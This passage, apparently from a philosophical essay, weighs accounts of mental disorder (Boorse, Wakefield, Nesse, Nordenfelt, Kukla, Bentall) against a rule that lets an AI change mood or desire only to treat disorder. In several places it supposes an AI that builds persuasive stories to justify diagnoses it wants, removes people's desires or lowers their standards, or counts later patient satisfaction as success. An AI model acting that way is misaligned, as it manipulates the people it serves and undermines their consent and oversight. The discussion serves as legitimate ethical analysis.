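Wakefield agrees that coughing and sneezing are not disorders, but says the flu that causes them is. Lilienfeld and Marino ask where the dysfunction in flu is, since the blocked airways are also the result of a defence. Flu is a weak example for them, because the virus kills cells that line the airways, and dead cells can't do their job. Their case of painful calluses is harder for Wakefield, because the thickened skin is performing its function of protecting against repeated friction.

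Lilienfeld and Marino cite conjectures that depressive symptoms are an adaptive response to loss. They also point out that negative affectivity, a tendency to strong unpleasant emotion, precedes episodes of major depression, and that people high in it see small setbacks as disasters. When such a person loses a job and becomes severely depressed, the mood system may be responding correctly to a signal that everything is lost.

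Wakefield replies that a normal response can still be a dysfunction if it occurs outside the situations for which it evolved. He compares this to cancer and irregular heartbeats, in which normal processes happen in the wrong conditions. Lilienfeld and Marino answer that a panicking patient's alarm system is receiving an extreme signal, unlike an organ that overreacts to a normal one.

One could then look for the fault in whatever produces the signal. But the tendency to see disaster varies continuously, so the problem of the missing boundary returns. To correct the signal, the AI would also have to change how a person interprets events, which is more intrusive than changing a mood.

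If much severe depression turned out to be an evolved defence working normally, the rule would exclude many of the people it was supposed to help. Wakefield could say that a response that ends in starvation or suicide has clearly gone beyond anything natural selection favoured. That is plausible for the worst cases, but it is less help to someone who is wretched for two months after being made redundant, keeps eating, and slowly recovers.

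### Old mechanisms in a new environment

A mechanism can also do what it evolved to do and still cause harm because the world has changed. Hunger evolved when food was often scarce, and it makes many people obese when food is always available. People with a phobia of blood faint because their blood pressure drops, which may once have limited bleeding but is of little use now that wounds can be bandaged.

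Wakefield answered in 1999 that such behaviour is not disordered, because "that is how humans are designed". Lilienfeld and Marino reply that people do regard many of these conditions as disorders. They adapt one of his examples, a gene variant that makes its carriers need more folic acid. On his account the carriers are healthy, because the variant is a product of selection and a small change in diet keeps them well. But if food supplies deteriorated until all the carriers developed severe anaemia, doctors would surely say they were ill, although the gene had not changed.

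Of the mismatch cases, addiction is the closest to an AI acting on people's desires. The neuroscientist Marc Lewis argues that addiction comes from the brain's normal capacities for seeking pleasure and forming habits, and so is not a disease. Wakefield disagrees in *Can the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis Explain Why Addiction is a Medical Disorder?* (2017), partly because the addict has become sensitised to substances the brain did not evolve to handle.

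By this reasoning, a craving for a pleasure electrode would also be a disorder, because our ancestors never encountered one. An AI that implanted the electrode would be causing the kind of condition it is supposed to treat.

But this reasoning is hard to limit to drugs, because brains did not evolve for social media, night shifts or living alone either. If unhappiness counts as disordered whenever its trigger is new, an AI could be allowed to treat most people in any modern city, but if a new trigger never makes a condition a disorder, addicts may not qualify for treatment. Wakefield needs to distinguish new stimuli that damage a mechanism from those that only upset the person. For drugs, there is at least some hope of finding the damage in the brain.

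### How people judge cases

Wakefield tests his account against widely shared judgments about what counts as a disorder. He and his colleagues have also run experiments on those judgments, mostly using conduct disorder, a diagnosis for young people who persistently break rules and harm others.

In *Should the DSM-IV Diagnostic Criteria for Conduct Disorder Consider Social Context?*, Wakefield, Pottick and Kirk (2002) noted that the manual's criteria listed only behaviour, although its text said that clinicians should diagnose conduct disorder only if an internal dysfunction caused the symptoms, and not if the young person was reacting to a bad environment. They found that people who read case descriptions meeting all the criteria were less likely to see a disorder if the behaviour looked like a normal reaction to harsh surroundings.

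Wakefield, Kirk and colleagues used similar descriptions with 250 social-work students in *Disorder attribution and clinical judgment in the assessment of adolescent antisocial behavior*. The survey for *Treating the Child or Syndrome* (2017) was sent to 1,540 experienced psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers. Its nine versions varied the young person's ethnicity (Black, white or Hispanic) and whether the description gave the symptoms alone, suggested an internal dysfunction, or suggested a normal response to a difficult environment. The behaviour was the same in every version, so any difference in the answers had to come from the context or the ethnicity.

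Wakefield reports that lay people's judgments about delinquent behaviour parallel those of professionals. In a related study, *Health, Disease, and the Medicalization of Low Sexual Desire*, Varga, Latham and Stegenga (2025) found that a condition's cause affected whether people called it a disorder. How the person in the story felt about it affected whether people thought medicine should intervene. Perceived dysfunction affected both judgments.

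These experiments are good evidence that people look for something wrong inside a person before they call a condition a disorder. But someone who had never heard of natural selection could give the same answers, so the experiments only weakly support the evolutionary part of the account.

Lilienfeld and Marino instead think "disorder" is a Roschian concept, named after Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist who studied how people sort things into categories. Such a concept has no defining features, so people apply it by comparing each case with an ideal example. Here the example is a typical "diseased person", and its central feature is a vague sense that something has gone wrong in the body or mind and needs fixing. Wakefield compares disorder to water, which people could recognise long before chemists discovered what it was. On Lilienfeld and Marino's view, disorder is more like a lake, which is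 real even though no fact of nature determines how small it must be to count as a pond.

Lilienfeld and Marino discuss all 12 thought experiments that Wakefield had published to try to refute this view. For example, people think that someone whose IQ suddenly falls from 120 to 90 has a disorder, but not someone whose IQ has always been 90. Wakefield says this is because a mechanism has failed in only the first person, whereas Lilienfeld and Marino say that a sudden decline makes people think something has gone wrong. They similarly argue that stomach pain from a tight belt is not a disorder because the sufferer can loosen the belt.

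The same explanation would cover the vignettes, since in a harsh neighbourhood, as with the belt, the problem lies outside the person. But the prototype view may fit results too easily. It allows hidden features as well as visible ones and doesn't fix in advance how much each one counts, so few results could contradict it, and the vignettes don't settle which view is right.

If Lilienfeld and Marino are right that people call a condition a disorder partly because they believe it needs treatment, the rule has a serious problem. An AI could not use disorder to decide who needs treatment without circular reasoning, and the feedback loop between new therapies and new diagnoses would return. A language model would probably have the same difficulty, because it learns the word "disorder" from people who use it this way.

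### False alarms from a working system

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse presents the hardest case for the rule when he compares anxiety to a smoke detector. People put up with a detector that goes off whenever they burn toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire.

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and being caught is as bad as losing 10,000. If *p* is the probability that the noise is a lion, staying put has an expected loss of *p* × 10,000 calories, so running is better whenever *p* is above 1%. An animal that runs from noises with a 1% chance of being a lion will run unnecessarily 99 times out of 100, even though its alarm is working properly.

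Human panic attacks may often be false alarms of this kind. If so, the sufferer has no dysfunction and therefore no disorder, however unpleasant the attacks are, so the AI is not allowed to block them. Yet blocking them is often safe. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* takes the apparent safety of drugs that suppress pain, cough and anxiety as evidence that these defences are often excessive.

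Nesse's numbers also show why blocking the alarm can do more good now than in the past. Suppose a noise that once had a 1% chance of being a lion now has a one in a thousand chance. Running from a thousand such noises uses 100,000 calories, while ignoring them all loses 10,000 on average. The alarm now does more harm than good even in terms of survival, although nothing in the animal has broken. Calories also leave out how fear feels, which influenced selection only through its effects on survival and reproduction. This is why *The evolution of personality disorders* warns that "excess" means something different to a clinician than to an evolutionary biologist.

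Bad luck can have the same effect as a change in the environment. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* describes how a sensible way of learning about danger can leave some individuals far too anxious. A boy who meets two vicious dogs and then avoids all dogs never finds out that most are friendly. By that paper's figures, 5–10% of people have pathological anxiety in a given year. Nobody knows how many of them have anxiety mechanisms that work as they evolved to, but even a small share would be millions of people the AI would have to turn away.

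Blocking a defence calls for caution. Nesse mentions patients who develop pneumonia after surgery because drugs suppressed their cough too well. People who are unusually free of anxiety also seem to survive less well than average, partly because they have more accidents. *Evolutionary psychiatry* notes that blocking a defence is usually safe but can be dangerous when the patient faces a real threat. For example, anxiety may help protect a woman whose violent former husband lives nearby.

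These are reasons to check what someone is afraid of before treating them, which an AI might do very well, but they don't justify a ban on treating anyone whose fear response works normally. Doctors already relieve the pain of childbirth and surgery, where the nerves are working normally, so a strict treatment-only rule would allow an AI to do less than doctors already do.

The rule's writers could add an exception for false alarms. This would be less risky than a general permission to improve mood, because removing unnecessary fear ends when no false alarms are left, whereas pleasure can always be increased. The AI would have to preserve the ability to respond to real danger. Still, the exception would rest on a judgment that the suffering isn't worth the protection it provides, and the rule was meant to spare the AI that kind of judgment.

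The exception might also extend to depression. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* reports a suggestion by Nesse and his colleagues that the same principle may apply there. But false alarms are harder to justify in depression, because a panic attack is over in minutes, while months of depression do a lot of harm. If a response does half as much harm as the disaster it prevents, it is worth having only when the disaster is more likely than not, so a well-adjusted system would produce few false alarms. Long depressions without an obvious cause are therefore better evidence of a dysfunction than frequent panic is.

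### Finding out what mood evolved to do

To apply the account, an AI would need to know what selection shaped mood to do, and the evidence is poor because moods don't fossilise. Low mood may save energy after a loss or make people give up on a hopeless goal, and these explanations can lead to different conclusions about the same patient. Someone who lies in bed for a month after a bereavement may be conserving energy, as the first explanation predicts, but the month in bed seems to serve no purpose if low mood evolved to make people abandon hopeless goals.

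Wakefield admits that discovering what is natural or dysfunctional "may be extraordinarily difficult". Lilienfeld and Marino think it is partly impossible in principle, because selection often favours a broad range of responses, with no single correct one to discover. The answer also depends on whether functions are defined by past or present selection. A response that is useful today could count as a dysfunction if functions were set in the distant past. But if present selection defines them, a burst appendix might not be a disorder, because the appendix may no longer give any advantage. Past selection is the safer standard for a rule about AI, since an AI that changes how people live could also change what selection favours now.

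An AI could proceed without the full history by adapting Wakefield's argument about acalculia, in which he infers a hidden dysfunction when someone fails at a task in conditions where people normally succeed. For mood, the AI could first look for causes in the person's life, such as debt, illness or loneliness, and help with those. If the misery continued after they were gone, the AI would have some evidence that a mechanism had failed. Careful doctors already do something close to this. But nobody's life is free of reasons to be unhappy, so an AI could nearly always find an excuse to wait, or decide that the remaining reasons were too small to matter.

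A capable AI could also write a persuasive evolutionary story for almost any diagnosis it wanted to make. Its goals would influence its opinions about the historical facts, though not the facts themselves. People would therefore have to settle what mood is for, at least provisionally, and decide who bears the burden of proof. If the AI had to prove a dysfunction, many severely depressed patients would go without help. If it could treat anyone whose mood it could not prove to be normal, the rule would prevent very few interventions.

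### Permitted and forbidden treatment

As under Boorse's account, the AI could treat severe depression and mania. It could also treat a drug addict's craving and help the woman who takes little pleasure in life, provided that good things fail to give her pleasure and she doesn't just lack them.

Under this definition, an AI could not alter the brain of someone in a bad marriage to console them, though it could help them leave. Nor could it remove a struggling musician's ambition, since desire presumably evolved in large part to make people want what they don't yet have. Whether lifelong gloom counts as a disorder would be a matter of convention, because gloom may vary by degree, with no natural boundary between normal and disordered.

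The AI would not give a drug or electrode to a man whose fear response works but is oversensitive, although his doctor might well prescribe something. The AI could still tell him that the noise outside was a cat. Nesse notes that better information reduces false alarms without making anyone less safe, and the rule would allow it because information affects fear through its ordinary causes. This would not be enough for many people with panic attacks, because they already know that nothing around them is a threat.

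## Disorder as a judgement of value

A man with frequent panic attacks may have an alarm system that works just as it evolved to. If so, he is not disordered on Wakefield's account. He can be on value-laden accounts, because the attacks are bad for him and a condition is a disorder wholly or mainly because it is bad for the person. An AI using such an account could help him without finding a broken mechanism or guessing how his ancestors lived.

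Defenders of this view accept that diseases involve biological processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think people call a process abnormal because it causes harm, not because biologists have independently shown that it is malfunctioning. Versions of the view differ in what kind of badness a condition must involve to count as a disease, and so in how much they would let an AI do to mood and desire.

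### Five ways of defining the badness

The World Health Organization's standard of complete well-being is the broadest. It explicitly requires more than "the absence of disease or infirmity", so a lonely person in perfect physical condition does not count as healthy under it.

According to the Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt, someone is completely healthy if their body and mind leave them able to reach all their vital goals, given accepted circumstances. The circumstances matter because a commuter who can't get to work during a flood isn't ill. Vital goals are what a person needs to be at least minimally happy in the long run, not just what they wish for. For most people, they would include eating, moving about and having some friends.

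Bill Fulford, a British psychiatrist and philosopher, describes illness as a failure to do things people ordinarily do without thinking, such as lifting an arm or remembering a name, when nothing seems to be in the way. A man who can't lift his arm because someone is holding it down is not ill, but if he still can't lift it when nobody is holding it, he has reason to think he is. Depression fits this pattern well, since a depressed woman may want to get out of bed and find that she can't, although nobody is stopping her.

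The philosopher Rachel Cooper defines a disease as a condition that is bad to have, that a person is unlucky to have, and that medicine could in principle treat. The requirement of bad luck excludes limits that everyone shares, such as being unable to fly, even if it would be nice not to have them.

In *What Counts as a Disease, and Why Does It Matter?*, Kukla (2022) gives up the search for a definition of disease. Researchers want categories that are useful to study, insurers need to know what to pay for, and patients may want relief from blame, so there is little reason to expect one concept to suit them all. Deaf parents can reasonably insist that their child's deafness is not a disease, and an insurer can reasonably list it as one so that people who want treatment can get it.

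Kukla asks when it is appropriate to call something a disease, and gives two conditions. Bringing it at least partly under medical control must serve a legitimate goal, and it must be possible to count it as pathological by medicine's own standards. A goal is legitimate, roughly, if it is acceptable under a society's loosely shared ethical and political norms.

### Bentall's proposal to diagnose happiness

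In a famous satirical paper, *A proposal to classify happiness as a psychiatric disorder*, the psychologist Richard Bentall (1992) proposed the diagnosis "major affective disorder, pleasant type" to argue that psychiatry cannot do without values. The criteria he applied were ones that psychiatrists used seriously. Dolan (2011), in *Is happiness a mental disorder?*, quotes one of them, which defines a disease as any deviation from the norm that gives the sufferer "some form of biological disadvantage".

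Happiness seems to meet the criteria:

| Criterion | Bentall's evidence |
|---|---|
| Statistically abnormal | Happiness is rare, at least on some definitions |
| Symptoms that occur together | Smiling, a carefree attitude and impulsive behaviour |
| Abnormal thinking | Happy people are bad at recalling unpleasant events, and overestimate their performance and their control over their surroundings |
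| Abnormal brain function | Electrical stimulation of areas deep in the brain can produce happiness |
| Biological disadvantage | Happy people tend to overeat and drink alcohol, which can shorten their lives |

Bentall rejects the natural objection, that people like being happy, as a value judgment and so out of place in a science. As the journalist Oliver Burkeman summarises his examples, an alcoholic who enjoys drinking still has a disorder, and so does a manic person who enjoys the mania.

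Psychiatrists can then either add happiness to their manuals or admit that values help to decide what goes into them. In a passage that the online archive Aphelis reproduces, Bentall writes that happiness could stay out only if psychopathology "openly declares the relevance of values to classification".

His reply about the alcoholic is weaker than it looks. A condition can be bad for someone who enjoys it, and a happy drinker may still be damaging her liver and losing her job. A defender of value-laden accounts can say that alcoholism is bad and happiness is good, however the people concerned feel about them. But then someone other than the patient may have to judge what is bad for her.

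### Whether Boorse or Wakefield can exclude happiness

Bentall's argument works well against a checklist of symptoms. It is less effective against an account that asks what mood is for.

Bentall's claim that happiness is rare seems false for ordinary happiness. The British Psychological Society reports a survey by Ad Bergsma and colleagues in which 89.1% of people without a mental disorder, and 68.4% of those with one, said they had often felt happy in the past four weeks. Since 16.5% of the sample had a disorder, about 86% of everyone surveyed had often been happy. The claim could instead be about constant bliss, which is certainly rare, but then Bentall's other evidence would have to be about bliss too, and the research on memory and self-assessment is mostly about people who are fairly cheerful.

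For Boorse, rarity alone does not make a state a disease, and a good mood after good news is what a healthy mood system should produce. *Comparing Happiness and Hypomania Risk* describes pleasant feeling as a sign that things are going well, which encourages people to approach what is around them. It also links being a happy person to resilience, good relationships and longer life. Nor is a good mood shown to be a fault because brain stimulation can produce it, since stimulation can also make someone's arm move.

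Wakefield also has an answer to the distorted thinking. Natural selection favours beliefs that help people survive and have children, whether or not they are accurate. Someone who slightly overrates his chances may try things that a more realistic person would not, and some of them will work. His optimism could be a mechanism working properly, as Nesse's oversensitive smoke detector is.

So both accounts can exclude ordinary happiness from disorder without calling it good. They would have more trouble if researchers found that the happiest 2% of people died a year or two early because they took more risks, and traced this to a part of the mood system that responded poorly to danger. Boorse would have to call their condition a disease. Wakefield's account also requires harm, so he could still ask whether these people were worse off, but that is a value judgment. Most people would probably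 say that a slightly shorter and much happier life was not a disorder, and their reason would be the happiness.

Bentall therefore gives good grounds for using values to remove some conditions from the list of disorders, but much weaker grounds for using them to add conditions, which an AI would need in order to treat someone who has no dysfunction. A purely biological rule has its own danger, since it might permit an AI to cure people of being too happy. Cook's *Is happiness a psychiatric disorder?* quotes Bentall's closing prediction of "happiness clinics and anti-happiness medications".

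### The high-jumper

If a disorder is whatever is bad for a person, a treatment-only rule might not restrict an AI at all. Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 100 and anyone below some level *T* has a disorder. The AI may treat people below *T*, and must stop when they reach it. Under the World Health Organization's definition, *T* is 100, so the AI never has to stop short of the maximum. If *T* were 30, the AI would have to leave most people alone. But the idea that disorders are bad does not determine *T*.

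Whether a state counts as bad also depends partly on the available alternatives. Someone at 70 on a scale of wellbeing has a good life, but if an AI could easily bring her to 90, leaving her at 70 starts to look like a harm. The better the AI's methods, the more people will seem badly off without them. Some welfarist defenders of enhancement welcome this result. For defenders of a treatment-only rule it is a serious problem, because it removes the distinction between treatment and enhancement that their rule relies on.

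Nordenfelt's definition seems more careful, but a standard objection to it concerns Lily, an athlete whose vital goal is to become an accomplished high-jumper. She is fit and strong and trains hard, but she can't jump high enough. By his definition, Lily is not completely healthy because she can't reach a vital goal, though a less ambitious woman with identical legs would be, and gene therapy to strengthen Lily's muscles would count as treatment.

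Nordenfelt can reply that high-jumping is not one of Lily's vital goals, because she could be minimally happy without it. That is plausible for most athletes, but some people's happiness depends entirely on one ambition. If Lily would be wretched for life without a medal, she still counts as unhealthy under his definition.

The same problem arises for mood. Many people would list being happy among their most important goals, and someone who would settle for nothing less than being happy all the time could qualify for an electrode. A psychiatrist has already faced a similar request from a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who wanted to keep a stimulator setting that made her happy but did not relieve her symptoms.

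The definition has a worse consequence for desire. An AI could make Lily able to reach all her vital goals either by strengthening her legs or by making her stop caring about the high jump. Changing what she wants might well be easier and more reliable, and afterwards she would be completely healthy by Nordenfelt's standard. The struggling musician's ambition, which was safe under Boorse's and Wakefield's accounts, would be at risk for the same reason.

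If vital goals are the things a person needs for minimal happiness, someone whose brain is constantly stimulated by an electrode may need little except food and power for the electrode. To avoid this conclusion, Nordenfelt's defenders would have to say that happiness means being pleased with how one's life is actually going, and that a feeling produced by an electrode doesn't count. That view of happiness is reasonable, but it protects people only if the AI is also forbidden to lower their standards until they are pleased with any life at all.

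### Thresholds, luck and medical treatment

The simplest repair is to count only serious shortfalls as disorders. Nordenfelt's minimal happiness is a threshold of this kind. The philosopher Rem Edwards proposed another in 1981. His definition, quoted in *Rationality in Mental Disorders*, limits mental illness to undesirable deviations that mainly involve an "extreme and prolonged inability" to deal rationally with oneself and one's surroundings. Very few people who are merely less happy than they could be would meet it.

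A low threshold prevents an AI from raising mood without limit, which is the more important failure to prevent, but it works less well for deciding whom to treat. A man in a bad marriage may be below any reasonable threshold of happiness, and if low well-being is itself the disorder, he qualifies just as a patient with severe depression does. Edwards's threshold would exclude him because he can still run his life, but it would also exclude many people with milder depression who go to work every day.

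People must also agree on where to set the threshold, and societies differ in how happy they think a person should ideally be. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) reports that countries with higher ideals of happiness also tend to have more bipolar disorder, with correlations above 0.4 when the measures are combined. Nobody knows whether the ideal causes the illness, or whether the same individuals have both. Still, letting an AI take its threshold from a society's ideal would be unwise, because a society that admired constant high spirits would classify ordinary calm as a problem.

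Cooper's requirement of bad luck correctly excludes Lily, who is not unlucky to lack the ability to jump at championship level, because hardly anyone has it. Nor is a contented person unlucky not to be elated. But luck depends on what other people have. If most of her neighbours had already had their moods raised, someone who was only contented would be unlucky, and an AI could treat her. An AI that obeyed the treatment-only rule would not start this process, because the rule would forbid it to make the neighbours elated. But a clinic or a foreign AI that followed no such rule could start it, and the treatment-only rule would then not require anyone to stop.

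The requirement that a disorder be potentially treatable by medicine excludes very little, because a capable AI could probably find a drug or a form of stimulation that relieved almost any unhappiness, including unhappiness about money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people are often badly off without being ill, for instance because they are poor, have no sense of humour or keep choosing destructive relationships. Someone who defines disorder by its badness therefore has to explain which kinds of badness are medical, which is hard to do without mentioning malfunction.

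The philosopher John Harris tries to define disorder by what we expect of doctors. On his account, a condition is a disorder if it makes someone worse off and emergency room staff would be negligent not to remedy it if they could. The encyclopedia objects that immigrants who don't speak the local language are also worse off, so the test might require emergency staff to teach it to them. Harris could reply that no one would call the staff negligent for not teaching a language. But that seems to be because we already know that not speaking it isn't a medical problem, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

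Shane Glackin, who defends a value-laden account, thinks no further explanation is necessary. On his view, we treat some conditions as medical and others as social or legal because that is the morally right thing to do. He may be right, but then the treatment-only rule can't settle whether an AI should be allowed to change a person's mood, because we would have to answer that question before we could say whether the person had a disorder.

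Fulford's account does better than the others here, because a failure of ordinary action is a specific kind of badness. Lily is not ill, because clearing a bar at two metres is not an ordinary action. The man with panic attacks is ill if he wants to go into a shop and can't make himself do it. A contented person does not fail at any ordinary action, but someone who lay in bed all day with an electrode running, without eating or washing, would arguably be very ill.

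But the woman who takes little pleasure in life while working and raising her children is a difficult case for Fulford, because she does everything she sets out to do, and it is unclear whether enjoying things is an action she fails to perform. A widower who can't face cooking for himself in the month after his wife's death does fail at something ordinary, so an AI would need some further reason to leave him alone. What counts as ordinary could also change. If most people had an AI that kept them energetic for 16 hours a day, tiring at six in the evening might begin to look like a failure.

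### Leaving it to social agreement

Kukla's account relies on agreement instead of a threshold, and medicine's own standards provide some protection. Kukla gives the example of patients who describe cosmetic surgery as correcting a mismatch between their outer appearance and an inner self. The surgery may please them, but medicine does not recognise an inner self with a particular nose shape, so there is no pathology to treat. Similarly, an AI could not call a contented person diseased as long as medicine did not classify contentment as pathological.

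This protection lasts only as long as medicine's standards do. Kukla thinks that whether to medicalise a condition depends on what medicine can currently offer. Early in the twentieth century, a diagnosis of Down syndrome did more harm than good, because there were few effective therapies and doctors sent many people with it to institutions. Better therapies and attitudes have changed that. Kukla's account therefore allows the same feedback loop between treatments and diagnoses as Stein, Palk and Kendler's.

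The account is also an odd basis for a rule. An insurer that asks whether a condition is a disease is partly asking whether to pay for its treatment. Someone writing a rule about AI would partly be asking whether an AI should be able to change the condition. On Kukla's view, a condition can be a disease for one purpose and not for another, so it would be a mistake to take the answer from a list that doctors and insurers made for their own purposes. Kukla says that nobody has the expertise to settle all these questions, and that the best anyone can hope for is consensus when a large decision requires it. An AI should not be the one to declare that a consensus exists.

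### A diagnosis for runaway slaves

People can also agree on a monstrous value judgement. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described "drapetomania", a disease that supposedly made enslaved people run away, and another that supposedly made them neglect their masters' property.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between judging that a condition is bad for the person who has it and judging that it is bad for everyone else, and notes that the second judgment is sometimes presented as the first. Drapetomania is a clear case, since running away was bad for slaveholders. *Happiness-deficit disorder* (2011) is a much milder one. It recommends a form of mental healthcare partly because the care pays for itself within two years and increases economic output. The patients presumably benefit too, but an AI that counted output as a benefit would have a reason to treat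 unhappy workers before unhappy pensioners.

Some value-laden accounts give no grounds for saying that Cartwright was wrong. The philosopher Tristram Engelhardt held that a disease is whatever medicine recognises as one, so masturbation really was a disease while doctors treated it as one. On this view, drapetomania would also have been a disease if the medical profession had accepted Cartwright's diagnosis. Kukla disagrees, saying that drapetomania was never a legitimate disease, because the goals it served were illegitimate. That is surely right, but it helps only people who already know that slavery is wrong. Most slaveholders in 1851 thought their goals were legitimate, and an AI that followed their shared norms would have agreed.

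Nordenfelt's definition could go wrong even though it refers to the person's own goals. An enslaved man who wants to be free can't reach that goal in circumstances his society accepts. By that definition, he would not be completely healthy, and an AI could make him healthy by removing his desire for freedom. Nordenfelt would no doubt say that slavery is not an acceptable circumstance, but then we have to judge the society morally before we can diagnose the man.

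Boorse and Wakefield can dismiss the diagnosis more easily, because there is no reason to think that wanting to escape captivity is a failure of any mechanism, and plenty of reason to think the opposite. Wakefield's harm condition does refer to social values, but he has since said that it would be "absurd" to let a society's attitudes at a given moment decide what is harmful. Ballesteros and Batalla (2024), in *Valuable Harmful Dysfunctions*, explain that he means values that have survived criticism, and harm that comes directly from the dysfunction. The harm of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, counts because it is direct, even though it is social. The harm that prejudice does to gay people doesn't count.

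One could also require that a condition be bad by the person's own standards. The runaway does not think his wish for freedom is an illness, so nobody could treat it. This is a good safeguard against oppressors, but it doesn't settle what to do when a person agrees that a condition hurts him and still refuses to call it an illness.

### Améry's resentment

The writer Jean Améry survived torture and Auschwitz. More than 20 years later he still felt, as he put it, that he was dangling by his dislocated arms. He no longer trusted other people to spare him or help him, and he could not look forward to the future. Psychiatrists usually diagnosed survivors like him with *KZ-Syndrom*, or concentration camp syndrome, whose symptoms included poor sleep, irritability, memory problems and a loss of initiative.

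Améry accepted that his sense of time was in some way disordered but refused the diagnosis. In an essay from 1966, he defended his resentment as a moral stance. West Germany was growing rich, and many people wanted the victims to forgive and move on. Améry held on to his resentment "in order that the crime become a moral reality for the criminal". He called his condition "of a higher order than that of healthy straightness" and claimed a right to object to any natural process, including healing over time.

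Ballesteros and Batalla use Améry's case against Wakefield. Wakefield accepts that long and terrible distress can be a normal response to trauma, but he expects a normal response to end eventually, with the person adapting to a changed life. Améry's distress did not end, which suggests a dysfunction, and it left him lonely and afraid, which is harm by almost anyone's standards. Wakefield would therefore have to say that Améry had a disorder. Ballesteros and Batalla think this is wrong, because his condition had moral value. They admit they can only speculate about whether he had a dysfunction in Wakefield's sense, but their argument requires only that someone could have a condition that meets Wakefield's criteria and still has moral value.

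One reply is that Améry had a disorder and was free to leave it untreated. This reply is strong when applied to a rule about AI, since the rule would permit treatment without requiring it. Ballesteros and Batalla reject it because they think a diagnosis stops people from taking a moral claim seriously. If doctors had explained Améry's resentment as a symptom, Germans would have had less reason to ask whether he was right about them.

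Yet diagnosis also helped survivors. When Helmut Paul and Hans-Joachim Herberg argued in 1963 that persecution could cause lasting psychological damage, they met fierce opposition. Some German psychiatrists instead blamed the survivors' symptoms on weak constitutions. A survivor who needed official recognition of what the Nazis had done to her had good reason to want the label that Améry refused. Kukla's account is compatible with both choices, because the two survivors would use the concept for different and equally legitimate purposes.

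Ballesteros and Batalla suggest that a definition of disorder should ask whether a person can flourish, or live a meaningful life, given their own history. They argue that the most meaningful life available to Améry was one in which he could keep his resentment. They would add this question to the requirement of a dysfunction, so it could only reduce the number of people an AI may treat. If it replaced that requirement, anyone whose life could be more meaningful would become a patient, and the problem of the high-jumper would return.

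Améry's case also shows why consent may not be enough. Relieving his distress might have removed his demand that Germans face what they had done, and he might have been grateful afterwards. An AI that judged its work by its patients' later satisfaction would have counted this as a success. Patients have to be able to refuse before treatment begins, and their refusal has to count. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", and a doctor who believed in that diagnosis could take a patient's protests as further evidence of illness.

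## Where restoring mood ends and enhancing it begins

Suppose an AI has correctly diagnosed a patient's depression and she wants treatment. The AI still has to decide how much better to make her feel. This decision rarely comes up with antidepressant tablets, because they seldom raise anyone's mood too far. But with deep brain stimulation, someone has to set the current, and a stronger current can change a person's mood within minutes.

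### A patient who wanted to be a "little happier"

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalised anxiety. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and his symptoms had improved. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each.

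| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which would also make the $5,000 battery last longer. The next day the man felt fine, but he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up before he went home, because he thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He explained that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that mood needs room to rise and fall so that good events can feel good. The patient gave in, but soon stopped coming for check-ups.

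Anxiety was one of the man's symptoms, and it vanished only at 4 volts, where he was happiest. An AI told to minimise anxiety would therefore have chosen 4 volts and made him ecstatic as a side effect. To choose 3 volts, which may look like the setting that only treats the illness, it would have needed to know that some anxiety is healthy and to pick the weakest setting that brought his anxiety down to a normal level.

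Synofzik discussed the case with the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer and the medical ethicist Joseph Fins. They concluded that the benefits of stimulation come in degrees, and that a change of settings can turn healthy pleasure into mania or its milder form, hypomania. Doctors therefore have to look at how a mood affects each part of the person's life. The three found no convincing objection in principle to using electrodes to make healthy people happier, but they objected on practical grounds, because nobody had shown that it helps, it could do severe harm, and it costs a great deal.

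These are good reasons for a doctor to refuse, but they give little support to a permanent treatment-only rule. An AI that found a cheap and safe way to raise mood would remove two of them, and could test the third on volunteers. Synofzik's point about leaving room for mood to move would still hold, since someone who is always at 10 can't be cheered up by good news. But it is a much stronger objection to a constant 10 than to a small, lasting shift from 5 to 6, which was roughly what his patient wanted.

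### Happiness without relief

The Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys was using stimulation to treat a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder when one setting suddenly made her very happy but did not reduce her compulsions. She asked him to leave it on. Denys told her that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

One professional code allows such surgery only to restore normal function and relieve distress. The happy setting seems to have relieved her distress without restoring function, so it served only one of the code's two aims.

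The Dutch philosopher Maartje Schermer thinks Denys was probably right, but not simply because a doctor's job is to treat illness. Whether making the woman happier counted as treatment depends on how health is defined. It did not count on Boorse's account, but it might have on Nordenfelt's if happiness was one of her vital goals. Schermer therefore asks whether the woman was actually better off.

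Schermer uses the philosopher Wayne Sumner's view of well-being, on which a person's life goes well if she is satisfied with it, knows the facts about it and judges it by her own values. The woman's compulsions may still have kept her from working or having close relationships. Once she understood that the current was causing her happiness and that her illness was unchanged, she might well have concluded that her life was no better. But Schermer also allows that an informed patient could reasonably prefer the current if the alternative was to be just as disabled and also miserable, and that she would then be better off with it.

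The stimulation might also have influenced the request. Schermer thinks the wish could still have been the woman's own, provided she understood how the change came about and identified with it, even if only afterwards. But a doctor is not obliged to carry out a patient's wish just because it is genuine.

As Améry's case showed, approval after the event is a risky standard for an AI. Schermer says it would be reassuring if a patient approved of the stimulation both with the device on and with it off. Requiring an AI to get both approvals would be sensible and simple to apply, since stimulation is easy to interrupt.

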